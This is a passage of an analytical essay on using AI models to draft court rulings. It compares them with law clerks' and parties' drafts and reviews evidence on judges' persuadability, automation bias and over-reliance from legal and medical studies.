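A more serious worry is that a draft might favour whichever side has the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving a model the facts, the legal issue and arguments for each side written by other models. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, researchers called the extent of the persuasion "striking" and warned that it would give an advantage to those who can afford the best advocates. This makes it more plausible that, as Rodriguez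 suspected, the tool in the Texas election case used the legal test of the side with more briefs. Good advocacy persuades human judges too, but a judge who knows that one party has no lawyer can make allowances, and she may not realise that the draft was written without them.

A model would probably pull judges' sentences towards the middle. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than the paper suggests, because a model that always returned the average would score perfectly even if the average were far too harsh.

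### From opinion pieces to rulings

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives judges AI drafts with opposite outcomes. The largest trial of AI in courts, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly varied 1,559 Pakistani judges' training and access to an AI assistant, but did not give them drafts favoring different outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice.

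The opinion experiments probably overstate the effect on judges in one respect. Their participants saw arguments for only one side, some of which may have been new to them, and had no case file to check. A judge has normally heard both sides, so a draft should seldom contain an argument that is new to her. Having heard both sides protects her less when the other side didn't appear or argued badly. It also wouldn't remove the part of the effect that seems to come from encountering an argument while writing.

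An existing view offers some protection too. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. But participants' opinions about the death penalty still moved in the later experiment, even though many people already have views on it.

When a judge has already decided to dismiss a claim and asks a model for reasons, her instruction is much like the one researchers secretly gave the slanted assistants in their experiments, except that she chooses the side. The draft is then more likely to entrench her decision than to reverse it, much as delegating the reasons reinforced judges' biases in Liu's study. If she instead reads a full draft before deciding, the direction comes from the model, and her situation is closer to the experiments with slanted assistants.

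Even a small shift could matter in close cases. Suppose judges' leanings in such a case follow a bell curve centred on the line between granting and refusing the claim, and drafts favouring opposite outcomes move those leanings about 0.4 standard deviations apart, as far as the two assistants moved people in the 2023 survey. Then about 16 rulings in 100 would depend on which draft the judge received. In a clearer case, where 95 judges in 100 would grant the claim unaided, the same shift would change about 4 rulings in 100.

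## What drafts by law clerks and by the parties show

Judges signed other people's drafts long before language models existed. Law clerks write most of these drafts, and occasionally a judge asks the winning side's lawyers to write one. Supporters of AI drafting infer that a judge can leave the writing to someone else and still decide the case. Researchers and appeal courts have both considered whether that is true.

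### How clerks draft rulings

A US Supreme Court justice has four law clerks and a federal appeals judge usually has two or three, according to *The Power of the Judicial Assistant/Law Clerk* (Holvast, 2016). Most clerks are recent graduates of elite law schools who stay for a year. They research the case, write the judge a memo before the hearing, discuss the result with the judge, and then usually write the first draft of the opinion. *Is the Judge or the Clerk Making the Decision?* (Holvast and Mascini, 2020) cites surveys in which 97.4% of federal trial judges and 94.9% of federal appeals judges delegated drafting. When William Rehnquist led the Supreme Court, John Paul Stevens was the only justice who wrote his own first drafts, according to *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (Peppers and Zorn, 2008).

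Most American judges give the clerk detailed instructions, and the draft goes back and forth between them. Two federal appeals judges disagreed about whether this process makes the text the judge's own. Harry Edwards wrote in 1983 that a conscientious judge won't release an opinion until its words match the judge's views precisely. Richard Posner answered in 2006 that judges "fool themselves" if they think careful editing is enough. He also thought that judges lose something when they stop writing.

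Dutch trial courts involve their judicial assistants even more closely. The court assigns an assistant to a case rather than to a judge, and many assistants make a career of the job, so some have more experience than the judges they work for. The assistant prepares a memo on the case, keeps the record of the hearing, attends the judges' private deliberations and may speak there, and then writes the first draft. Assistants had drafted all 62 of the Dutch district court judgments that Holvast examined. In the US appeals courts, only the judges may enter the deliberation room, and in England the assistants at the Supreme Court do research and comment on drafts but don't write judgments. Clerks are therefore a weaker precedent for AI drafting in some countries than in others.

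When Holvast and Mascini surveyed 80 Dutch administrative judges, few said they often signed a draft unchanged or let an assistant write one without instructions. But the judges adopted the assistant's account of the facts and procedure unchanged much more often, in roughly two out of five cases, estimated from the ranges they ticked. Some of the UK judges in the focus groups wanted AI to draft the same part of the ruling. Judges seem to edit that part least, although an appeal court will rely on it.

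### Who wrote the opinion

Judges rarely reveal who drafted what, so researchers have looked for evidence in the text. They count function words, such as "the", "of" and "which", because writers choose these mostly by habit, whatever the subject. The pattern in a justice's opinions should vary more if a different set of clerks writes them each year than if one person writes them all. *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions* (Rosenthal and Yoon, 2011) used this method to find the justices with the most variable style, who may have relied most on their clerks.

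*A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* extended the approach to every decision in the Court's history. Variation in style grew as the justices gained more clerks, which is consistent with clerks writing more of the text. But other things also changed over those two centuries, including the kinds of cases the Court heard.

*Ghostwriters on the Court* is a more direct test because it examined first drafts from a single term of the Court, 1985. Thurgood Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to his clerks, while Lewis Powell worked on each opinion with several clerks. The clerks' individual styles were detectable in both justices' drafts but clearer in Marshall's, which is consistent with the justices' reputations.

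These studies leave little doubt that clerks write much of what justices sign. They can't show whether clerks changed any decisions, because a clerk can choose common words such as "of" throughout an opinion without affecting who wins.

But style does reveal something about the drafter. In *Does Delegation of Drafting Duties to Law Clerks Result in Judgments*, Mascini and Holvast (2023) analysed 4,642 Dutch judgments from 2020. They expected experienced clerks to write with more confidence, which they took to mean shorter judgments with less standard wording and fewer legal references. The experienced clerks did use less standard wording and fewer references, but their judgments were longer.

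The same article describes the Court of Justice of the European Union, where some legal assistants have served for 20 to 25 years. One interviewee complained that they no longer accept edits to their drafts, and that their judges trust them too much to notice. A model would presumably accept edits more readily, but a judge who has found it reliable for years may likewise stop checking its drafts.

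### A memo that favours one side

Judges believe that clerks influence them. In an American survey that Holvast and Mascini cite, state high court judges estimated that a clerk had changed their view of the outcome in an average of 10% of cases. Among the 80 Dutch judges, 61% said the assistant had made a considerable or very considerable contribution to the outcome of a recent case, and only one said the assistant had made none. These reports can't include any influence the judges didn't notice.

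Holvast and Mascini therefore ran an experiment on some of the same judges. The case was about a mayor who had ordered a mother and her three children out of their home because of drugs found there. The mother asked the court to suspend the eviction. All the judges read the same description of the case. One group also received an assistant's memo stressing the facts in the family's favour, and another received a memo stressing the facts in the mayor's favour. Neither memo told the judge what to decide. The judges then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to suspend the eviction.

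| What the judge read | Average rating | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Case and memo favouring the family | 7.0 | 6.1 to 7.9 |
| Case only | 5.3 | 4.2 to 6.4 |
| Case and memo favouring the mayor | 5.0 | 4.1 to 6.0 |

The memo favouring the family made judges significantly more willing to suspend the eviction. The memo favouring the mayor had no detectable effect. It's unclear why the effects differed, and with 63 judges split between three groups, the difference may be partly due to chance. The judges also gave a rating rather than a ruling, and only about 27% of those invited took part.

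Still, this survey is the closest thing we have to a test of how slanted AI summaries affect real judges. The judges knew that it was about assistants' influence, which should have put them on guard, and the memo made no recommendation that they could have resisted. The survey didn't test draft rulings, and Holvast and Mascini noted in 2020 that nobody had studied whether drafting by assistants affects outcomes.

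The order in which judges read the memo and the file may matter too. Most of the Dutch district judges in Holvast's earlier fieldwork read the memo first and used it to guide their reading of the file. A few sometimes read the file first to avoid becoming biased.

### Clerks' politics and justices' votes

In *Legal Rasputins?*, the most thorough study of clerks' influence on real decisions, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) test whether US Supreme Court justices vote more conservatively in years when their clerks are more conservative.

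Bonica and colleagues measured the clerks' politics using records of political donations. They used an existing scale that places candidates from left to right by which donors they share, then places each donor by the candidates he or she supported. A clerk who gave mostly to candidates with conservative donors gets a conservative score. One point on the scale is one standard deviation among all American donors. Of the 1,599 people who clerked during the study period, 72% had made a donation, compared with about 5% of Americans. Few had donated before their clerkship, so the scores rest mostly on later donations, but people's politics tend to be fairly stable. Using only donations within five years of the clerkship gave a slightly larger effect.

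The researchers combined these scores with 66,209 votes that the justices cast between 1960 and 2009. Simply comparing clerks and votes would be misleading, because justices choose their clerks. A justice who is becoming more conservative will probably hire more conservative clerks and cast more conservative votes, even if he ignores everything the clerks tell him.

The timing of hiring offers a way round this problem. Justices usually choose clerks well before they start work. Suppose a justice moves to the right during 1990. He chose that year's clerks in 1989, so their politics can't reflect the move. If his votes still follow the politics of whichever clerks are in the office, the clerks are the likelier cause. Bonica and colleagues therefore looked at changes from one term to the next:

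change in conservative vote share = *β* × change in clerks' conservatism + term effect + justice's own trend + error

The term effect removes anything that affected all the justices in that year, such as an unusual set of cases. The justice's trend removes a steady drift to the left or right. The remaining effect, *β*, is the clerks' influence.

Bonica and colleagues estimated *β* at about 1 percentage point, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 1.8. A justice's most liberal and most conservative groups of clerks differed by an average of nearly two points on the scale, so replacing the first group with the second would add about two conservative votes in every hundred. They describe this as a 4% increase, since justices already cast about 47 conservative votes in every hundred.

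That effect is modest, but it was concentrated in the most important cases. The table gives the estimates as the same comparison between a justice's most liberal and most conservative clerks.

| Type of case | Extra conservative votes per 100 in these cases | In all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On the front page of the *New York Times* | 8 | 0 |
| Rated legally major by experts | 9 | −1 |
| Not unanimous | 4 | −2 |
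| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 6 | −1 |

For the first three rows, the article gives increases of 17%, 22% and 12%, which seem to be the differences between the two columns as a share of the justices' usual conservative votes. The negative numbers are small and could easily be noise. The last two rows are also a little hard to interpret, because a clerk who changes a justice's vote can turn a unanimous case into a divided one.

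### Persuasion or delegation

Bonica and colleagues considered two explanations. Under delegation, a justice leaves the work to a clerk and doesn't notice that the clerk's politics have affected it. This is most likely in minor cases that don't interest the justice. Under persuasion, the clerk convinces the justice, which is most likely in important and difficult cases, where the clerk cares more and the justice is less sure. The results fit persuasion much better.

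The researchers also checked whether clerks had more influence on justices who relied on them more for writing. The estimates were in that direction but too imprecise to be informative. So the evidence for persuasion depends almost entirely on which kinds of cases showed an effect, and the researchers rightly call it suggestive. Clerks might also slant their memos more heavily in famous cases they care about, which would produce the same pattern.

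If persuasion is the right explanation, clerks' influence is less worrying, as Bonica and colleagues point out, because the justice has heard an argument and accepted it. But clerks are then also a less useful precedent for AI drafting. Supreme Court justices normally vote before anyone writes the opinion, so most of the influence in this study probably came from memos and conversations before the vote. The study measured the combined effect of everything clerks do, so it doesn't show how much of that effect, if any, came from their drafts.

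One incident does isolate the effect of a draft. In 1963 Richard Posner, who later became a judge, was a clerk for Justice William Brennan. The justices had agreed on the outcome of *Sanders v. United States*, and Brennan told Posner to write the opinion. Posner misunderstood and drafted an opinion for the other side. According to Bonica and colleagues, Brennan and the other justices apparently found it convincing enough to change their votes.

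The story closely resembles an experiment that nobody has run, in which a judge who has decided one way receives a draft that goes the other way. It shows that deciding first doesn't always prevent a draft from reversing the decision, even at the highest level. The justices may well have been right to change their minds, since the draft evidently contained good arguments. A single case that people still retell sixty years later doesn't show how often this happens.

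### The objection that justices choose like-minded clerks

Clerks may appear to influence justices only because the two already agree. Peppers and Zorn confirmed that justices choose clerks with similar politics. Of the 532 former clerks who told them which party had been closer to their views during the clerkship, 397 named the Democrats. For a typical clerk, the predicted chance of being a Republican was 51% with the most conservative justices and 12% with the most liberal.

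Peppers and Zorn then estimated the clerks' influence while controlling for the justice's ideology. For a moderate justice in a criminal procedure case, going from all Republican to all Democratic clerks raised the predicted chance of a liberal vote from 39% to 52%. That 13-point increase is several times the overall effect that Bonica and colleagues found.

Much of the gap probably comes from how each study handled selection. The 13-point estimate uses a fixed score for each justice, so if a justice moved to the left over a career and hired more liberal clerks as a result, the estimate would attribute some of that shift to the clerks. When Peppers and Zorn used a score that changes over time, or allowed each justice a separate baseline, the effect fell by about half. Bonica and colleagues' method is stricter still and gives the smallest estimate, which is probably too low because it lacks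 data on clerks who never donated. Selection therefore explains much of the apparent influence, but some seems to remain even under the strictest test. Clerks from the years before and after had no detectable association with a justice's votes, as one would expect if the current clerks were the cause.

Justices' choice of clerks also limits the harm that clerks can do. A clerk who shares the justice's views will mostly push towards decisions that the justice would have made anyway. Some justices have wanted clerks who disagree with them. Antonin Scalia, for example, often hired a liberal "counter-clerk", perhaps because he valued having an opponent in the office.

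### When the winning side writes the ruling

Trial judges have sometimes asked the winning party's lawyers to draft the findings, or copied large parts of their written arguments. These drafts are openly one-sided, so appeal courts have had to decide how much a judge can copy before the ruling stops being the judge's own.

The leading American case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1985. Phyllis Anderson sued for sex discrimination after a North Carolina city chose a man over her to run its recreation programme. After the trial, the judge told the parties in a short memorandum that she had won and gave his main findings. He asked her lawyer to draft more detailed findings, let the city object at length, and then issued a version that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

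In Anderson v. Bessemer City, the Supreme Court criticised judges who copy findings drafted by the winning side word for word, because a lawyer who knows the judge has already decided in her client's favour may be tempted to exaggerate. But it held that even copied findings are the court's own, and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. It saw no reason to doubt that the findings in this case were the judge's own considered conclusions.

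In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a case of much heavier copying. The trial judge had awarded about 4 million Canadian dollars to the family of a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's written submissions, without saying so. The province's appeal court ordered a new trial.

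The Supreme Court disagreed. It started from a presumption that judges do their job with integrity, and held that copying alone doesn't rebut it. The losing side must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge didn't put his mind to the issues and decide them independently and impartially. This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them, so the court treated the reasons as his own. It then examined his findings of liability and held that most were wrong, upholding the claim against only one doctor, for failing to obtain the mother's informed consent.

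The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Crinion v. IG Markets*, also in 2013. About 94% of the words in the trial judge's judgment came from the winning side's closing submissions. The appeal judges strongly disapproved but let the judgment stand, because they were satisfied that the trial judge had considered both sides' arguments. One of them, Stephen Sedley, said that computers had made such copying easy to do and easy to prove.

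Copying from a model is even easier than copying from a party, but usually much harder to prove. The losing party in *Cojocaru* could compare the judgment with the submissions and count the copied paragraphs. If a judge adopts a model's draft, the parties can't show the copying unless the court keeps the draft or the judge leaves an obvious trace. At least one appeal court has annulled a conviction over a judge's use of AI, but under the Canadian test a party would normally struggle to find enough evidence to rebut the presumption.

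In *Anderson*, the US Supreme Court was reassured that the judge had written down his main findings first, that the losing side had been able to answer the draft, and that the final text differed from it. A judge using AI could easily write down the main findings first and revise the draft afterward. The losing side would get to answer the draft less often, because the court rules on AI compared earlier don't require judges to show it to the parties. Yet that answer is arguably the most useful of the three safeguards, since the losing side has the strongest reason to find what a draft left out.

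These cases are also weaker evidence about influence than they seem, because the courts asked whether the judge had genuinely considered the case and were willing to presume that the judge had. A judge can consider every issue conscientiously and still be influenced by the draft, so the draft may have changed a ruling that passes the legal test.

### How a model differs from a clerk

A judge who asks a clerk for a draft knows who wrote it. American judges usually select their own clerks and learn over the year where each one is careless or has strong opinions. A court's purchasing department normally supplies an AI model, and the next update may change how it behaves. This difference is smaller in the Netherlands, where court managers do most of the hiring and judges instead control the risk of relying on an assistant through daily work together. Mascini and Holvast (2020), in *Explaining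 Judicial Assistants' Influence*, found that the influence judges allowed an assistant depended on the risks they perceived, not on time pressure or the complexity of the case. If judges treat AI the same way, a tool's reputation may affect its influence more than the difficulty of the case does.

Clerks are also answerable for their work. A judge can dismiss one, and clerks in the US federal courts must follow a code of conduct. The threat of losing a job or a reputation gives a clerk a reason to be careful that a model doesn't have. But this makes little difference to the losing party, who can't question a clerk or a model, since only the judge answers publicly for the ruling.

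The clerk's ability to argue back is more important. In one survey, more than half of the former clerks from Rehnquist's Supreme Court who responded agreed that they had often tried to convince their justice. If a judge tells a clerk to dismiss the builder's claim for lack of notice, the clerk can return the next morning and report that the two payments make that reason hard to defend. This restores some of the protection that judges lose when they stop writing, because someone still discovers that the ruling can't be justified in writing. A model might not raise the problem unless the judge asks.

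The Dutch judges said that assistants rarely got them to change a decision after deliberations had ended. American clerks want a good reference, and a young clerk may hesitate to tell a senior judge that she is wrong. Because a model has no career at stake, a judge who routinely asks it for the best case against her decision might hear more disagreement from it than from a timid clerk.

A model may also cover the written record more thoroughly, because it can search the whole transcript for every question, which no clerk has time to do. But a Dutch assistant has sat through the hearing and can notice things a transcript may not show, such as a witness hesitating. A clerk can also often explain why a draft left something out, while a model will produce a plausible explanation that may not be the real cause of the omission.

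Doubt is easier to see in a clerk's draft than in a model's. A clerk can say "I'm not sure about paragraph 12" or leave a note in the margin, and a weak draft often looks weak. Mascini and Holvast's results suggest that even standard phrases and too many references may be signs of inexperience. A model's prose is usually just as smooth where the reasoning is poor. Developers could make models mark the passages most likely to be wrong, and judges can already ask for this, but the marks would help only if they were accurate.

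### One drafter in thousands of courtrooms

The biggest difference between clerks and AI may be scale. If 500 judges each decide 400 housing cases a year, and their clerks' drafts change 2 rulings in every 100, the drafts change 4,000 rulings a year. If half the clerks favour landlords and half favour tenants, the changes roughly cancel out across the country, though not for the people in those cases. If all 500 judges instead use the same model, which slightly favours landlords, and its drafts also change 4,000 rulings, tenants lose in all of them.

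An appeal might not correct this. If three appeal judges use the model that drafted the original ruling, they may get the same reading again, rather than the several independent readings that judges with different clerks bring to a case.

Clerks are less varied than the example assumes. They come from a handful of law schools, and the average Supreme Court clerk in Bonica and colleagues' data was nearly as liberal as Bill Clinton. Generations of clerks may have leaned the same way on some questions without anyone measuring it.

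A shared model is at least much easier to test than clerks are. Researchers needed five decades of votes to detect a small effect of clerks' politics. A court could give a model a thousand housing files, change details that shouldn't matter, and find out within days whether it favours landlords. If it does, the supplier can try to correct it for every court at once. This helps only if someone runs the tests and the courts act on the results.

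### Does it help that a model has nothing to gain?

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that a model, unlike a clerk, has no career or political stake in a case. Large law firms have paid former Supreme Court clerks signing bonuses of up to $350,000, so a clerk might draft an opinion to impress a future employer. The main worry about clerks in the United States is that they will pursue their own political goals, for example by lobbying a justice about abortion.

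That removes a reason for slanting a draft on purpose, but a draft can still be slanted unintentionally. In 1957, long before he became chief justice, Rehnquist dismissed the idea that clerks control justices' decisions, but he worried about "unconscious slanting" in the memos clerks wrote about which cases the Court should hear. A model's tendency to follow precedent and ignore sympathy suggests that it too can slant a draft without any motive. The companies that build models also have commercial interests, and may have cases of their own before the courts.

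Judges can allow for a bias more easily when they know about it. Scalia hired his liberal clerk for her views, so he could discount what she told him. A judge who believes that a model is neutral because it lacks preferences has no reason to discount its draft.

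## Whether judges catch a machine's mistakes

Courts that let AI help with rulings rely on the judge to correct the machine's mistakes. The main threat to this safeguard is automation bias, or accepting the machine's output unchecked. It leads to what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, people follow wrong output despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them to.

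Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant for unpaid rent. The draft ruling puts the debt at three months' rent, but the ledger in the file shows two. A judge who signs the draft makes an error of commission, which she could have avoided by comparing one sentence with the ledger. The draft also leaves out a letter in which the landlord agreed to wait for the money. She could check every sentence against its source and still not learn that the letter exists.

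Over-reliance means accepting a machine's wrong output on a question one would have answered correctly alone. A judge who accepts a machine's mistake might have made the same mistake without help, so researchers need to know how people perform unaided to measure over-reliance. Some of the most striking experiments don't include that comparison.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

The best evidence that judges don't simply defer to machines comes from the risk scores that many American courts use. One such score, the Public Safety Assessment, combines nine facts about an arrested person to help a judge decide whether to release them before trial. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) analysed the first experiment that randomised whether the judge saw the score. In the preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's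 decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards, though it may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky. Later analyses of 1,891 cases, reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found no significant effect on how often decisions proved too strict or too lenient.

Judges who saw the score made the decision it recommended 70% of the time. They might have made the same decision in most of those cases without seeing it, so the 70% figure may overstate how much they deferred to it.

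Judges in Virginia responded more to a tool that recommends alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. A recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who also studied Virginia's tool, found that its influence declined over time. If judges were getting into the habit of deferring to the tool, its influence should have grown.

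Judges can overrule a machine without having caught a mistake. Ho found that when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges were more likely to reject the recommendation if the defendant was Black. Stevenson and Doleac also found that race predicted departures from the tool's advice. Nothing suggests that these judges had noticed an error in the tool.

It is hard to tell from the records which overrides were right. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge and the tool agreed on an alternative to jail, compared with about 26% when the judge jailed them despite the tool's recommendation. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But the judges may have jailed people who seemed more dangerous in ways the tool couldn't measure, in which case the higher rate would partly support their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that always following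 the tool would have reduced jail time but slightly increased reoffending.

Some judges seem to correct these tools' mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who often overrode a pretrial risk score. A minority made better decisions than the algorithm, and these judges were less likely to release people whose case reports described aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a judge can make better decisions than an algorithm by using relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

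Surveys suggest that legal professionals are more receptive to algorithms than they say. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, questioned 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, some of them judges. Respondents expressed scepticism about algorithms, but when they predicted whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When they chose a sentence, they relied on the algorithm about as much as on a judge, and less than on a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer. The cases were hypothetical and the advice was much of the information respondents had, so a judge with a defendant in front of her has more reasons to disagree with an algorithm.

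### Why a draft is harder to overrule than a score

A judge can reject a risk score without finding out what is wrong with it. If the score is 7 out of 10 and she thinks the defendant is safe to release, she can release him. She may know that such scores are fairly crude. The pretrial tools in one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

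To correct a draft, a judge has to find the sentence that is wrong or notice that one is missing. If the mistake affects the conclusion, she may also have to rewrite several pages. The model worked from the same file she has, so she may lack the extra information that helped the better judges in Angelova's study. If she hasn't read the whole file, the model may have processed more of it than she has.

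The number of statements in a draft makes this worse. Suppose a 12-page draft contains 200 statements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The average draft then contains two errors. If the judge has an 80% chance of catching each error, which would be impressive for someone reading quickly, about a third of drafts will still contain at least one error when she signs them. Many of those errors won't matter. But a risk score doesn't create this problem, because it gives her only one claim to check.

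A draft ruling also gives reasons for its conclusion, so it is in effect a recommendation with a long explanation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites several experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. According to the medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently.

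### Law students checking debt cases

The most relevant experiment on reviewing AI output in court work is a 2026 study of default judgments in Los Angeles. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for judgment by default. Court staff should check that the creditor has met the legal requirements, such as proving the date of the last payment. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and its staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each.

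The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct. So the people checking these cases were already missing many errors.

Sixty-six law students then received 80 minutes of training and each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews used an AI tool that assessed each requirement, briefly explained its answer and linked it to the relevant passages in the file. Students using the tool were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and 25.9% faster.

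The average does not distinguish between missing a real defect and rejecting a valid claim. The table covers the five requirements that some cases failed. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy rates for 204 reviews in each group, so some may be off by one.

| Requirement | Defects present | Missed, unaided | Missed, with AI | False alarms, unaided | False alarms, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
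| Date of last payment | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 128 | 70 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Missed defects also fell, from 22 to 14, but the requirement that the sum match the complaint accounted for six of the eight fewer misses. On the other four requirements, students missed almost as many defects with the tool (13) as without it (15). On the debtor's address, the share of defects they caught fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one case.

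A false alarm delays a creditor with a valid claim, while a missed defect can let a company take part of someone's wages without proving the debt.

The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that an unaided student had reviewed correctly, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the students gained more by accepting correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones.

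This is encouraging evidence for AI in courts, but the tool was designed for a much easier kind of review than checking a draft ruling. It recommended an answer of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" to each question, and the student could click through to the supporting passage. A judge can't click through to a passage to check whether a draft has given too little weight to a witness's hesitation. The tool could also cause errors of omission, because it retrieved only four or ten pages for each question from files that averaged about 55. A student who read only the cited passages would miss evidence on a page the tool had failed to retrieve. The researchers report that the tool rarely missed relevant pages when they tested it during development.

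### How much the checking adds

On the payment-date requirement, the unaided students were wrong in 22% of reviews, the students with the tool in 12%, and the tool alone in 13%. Approving every recommendation unread would therefore have produced fewer errors than working unaided. Checking the recommendations lowered the error rate by only one more percentage point, or about two reviews in 204. Across the seven requirements, students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone on six and slightly worse on one, and their overall advantage wasn't statistically significant.

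The error rate with AI depends on how often the tool is wrong and what the reviewer does with its answers:

error with AI = (wrong outputs × share the reviewer misses) + (right outputs × share the reviewer spoils)

Suppose the students missed 40% of the tool's mistakes about payment dates, which fits the finding that they caught most of its mistakes overall. Missed mistakes then account for 13% × 40%, or about 5 percentage points of error. The other 7 points must come from cases where the tool was right but the student still answered wrong, which would be about one in every 13 correct recommendations.

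Now suppose the reviewers have far less time. They miss 80% of the tool's mistakes, but they disagree with it less, so they wrongly change only 2% of its correct answers. The error rate is again about 12%, but nearly nine in ten of the errors now come from the tool. A court that monitored only the overall error rate wouldn't notice that its staff had almost stopped checking.

Reviewers without the tool would also do worse with less time, so time pressure could make the tool look even better by comparison. Some evidence of this comes from Los Angeles, where the court rejected none of the 92 requests that the researchers sampled before knowing the result, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The unaided students were much stricter, perhaps because they had a checklist as well as more time. For this kind of work, the realistic alternative to AI may be a four-minute human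 review that catches very few defects.

Drafts can make decisions less accurate if the machine is wrong more often than the judge would be. Suppose drafts get a disputed question of fact wrong in 25% of cases, while a judge working alone would get it wrong in 15%. Assuming she never makes a correct draft wrong, she has to catch 40% of the wrong drafts to match her accuracy when working alone. If she catches 60%, her error rate falls to 10%. If she catches only 20% because of a heavy caseload, it rises to 20%. In that case, the draft helps only if she would have been wrong more than 20% of the time working alone under the same caseload.

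Whether review makes AI drafting safe depends on the task, the tool and the time available. A weak review does little harm when the tool is better than the person, but otherwise the reviewer has to catch its mistakes, and this is least likely in the overloaded courts that most want the tool. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding error rates for complete draft rulings. They would be hard to produce because someone would first have to establish the right answer. Even on the simple question of payment dates, the researchers' trained reviewers agreed with each other only 88% of the time.

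### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Averages can also hide how badly people do when the machine is wrong. Medical researchers have studied this more directly than legal researchers have, by deliberately inserting errors.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers randomly gave them either error-free suggestions or ones with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians who received the faulty suggestions did significantly worse, despite their training and their freedom to ignore ChatGPT.

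The trial doesn't show how much of the difference was over-reliance, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. Good advice may have raised one group's scores while bad advice lowered the other's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that helps separate the two effects. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy well below baseline, which means some people who would have been right without the AI were wrong with it.

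Experience seems to help people catch a machine's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
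|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that measured accuracy only in those cases would have missed that its experienced staff were much better at resisting bad advice. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen with a good tool, because few hospitals would keep one that was wrong in 30% of cases. But a more reliable tool would give its users fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong.

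Judges could be more or less vulnerable than radiologists to a machine's mistakes. Having heard both sides should protect a judge from some errors, but she has to check a draft against a whole file, while a radiologist checks one suggestion against one image.

### Rulings with invented authorities

Some judges have signed rulings with serious AI errors. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Both judges later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI.

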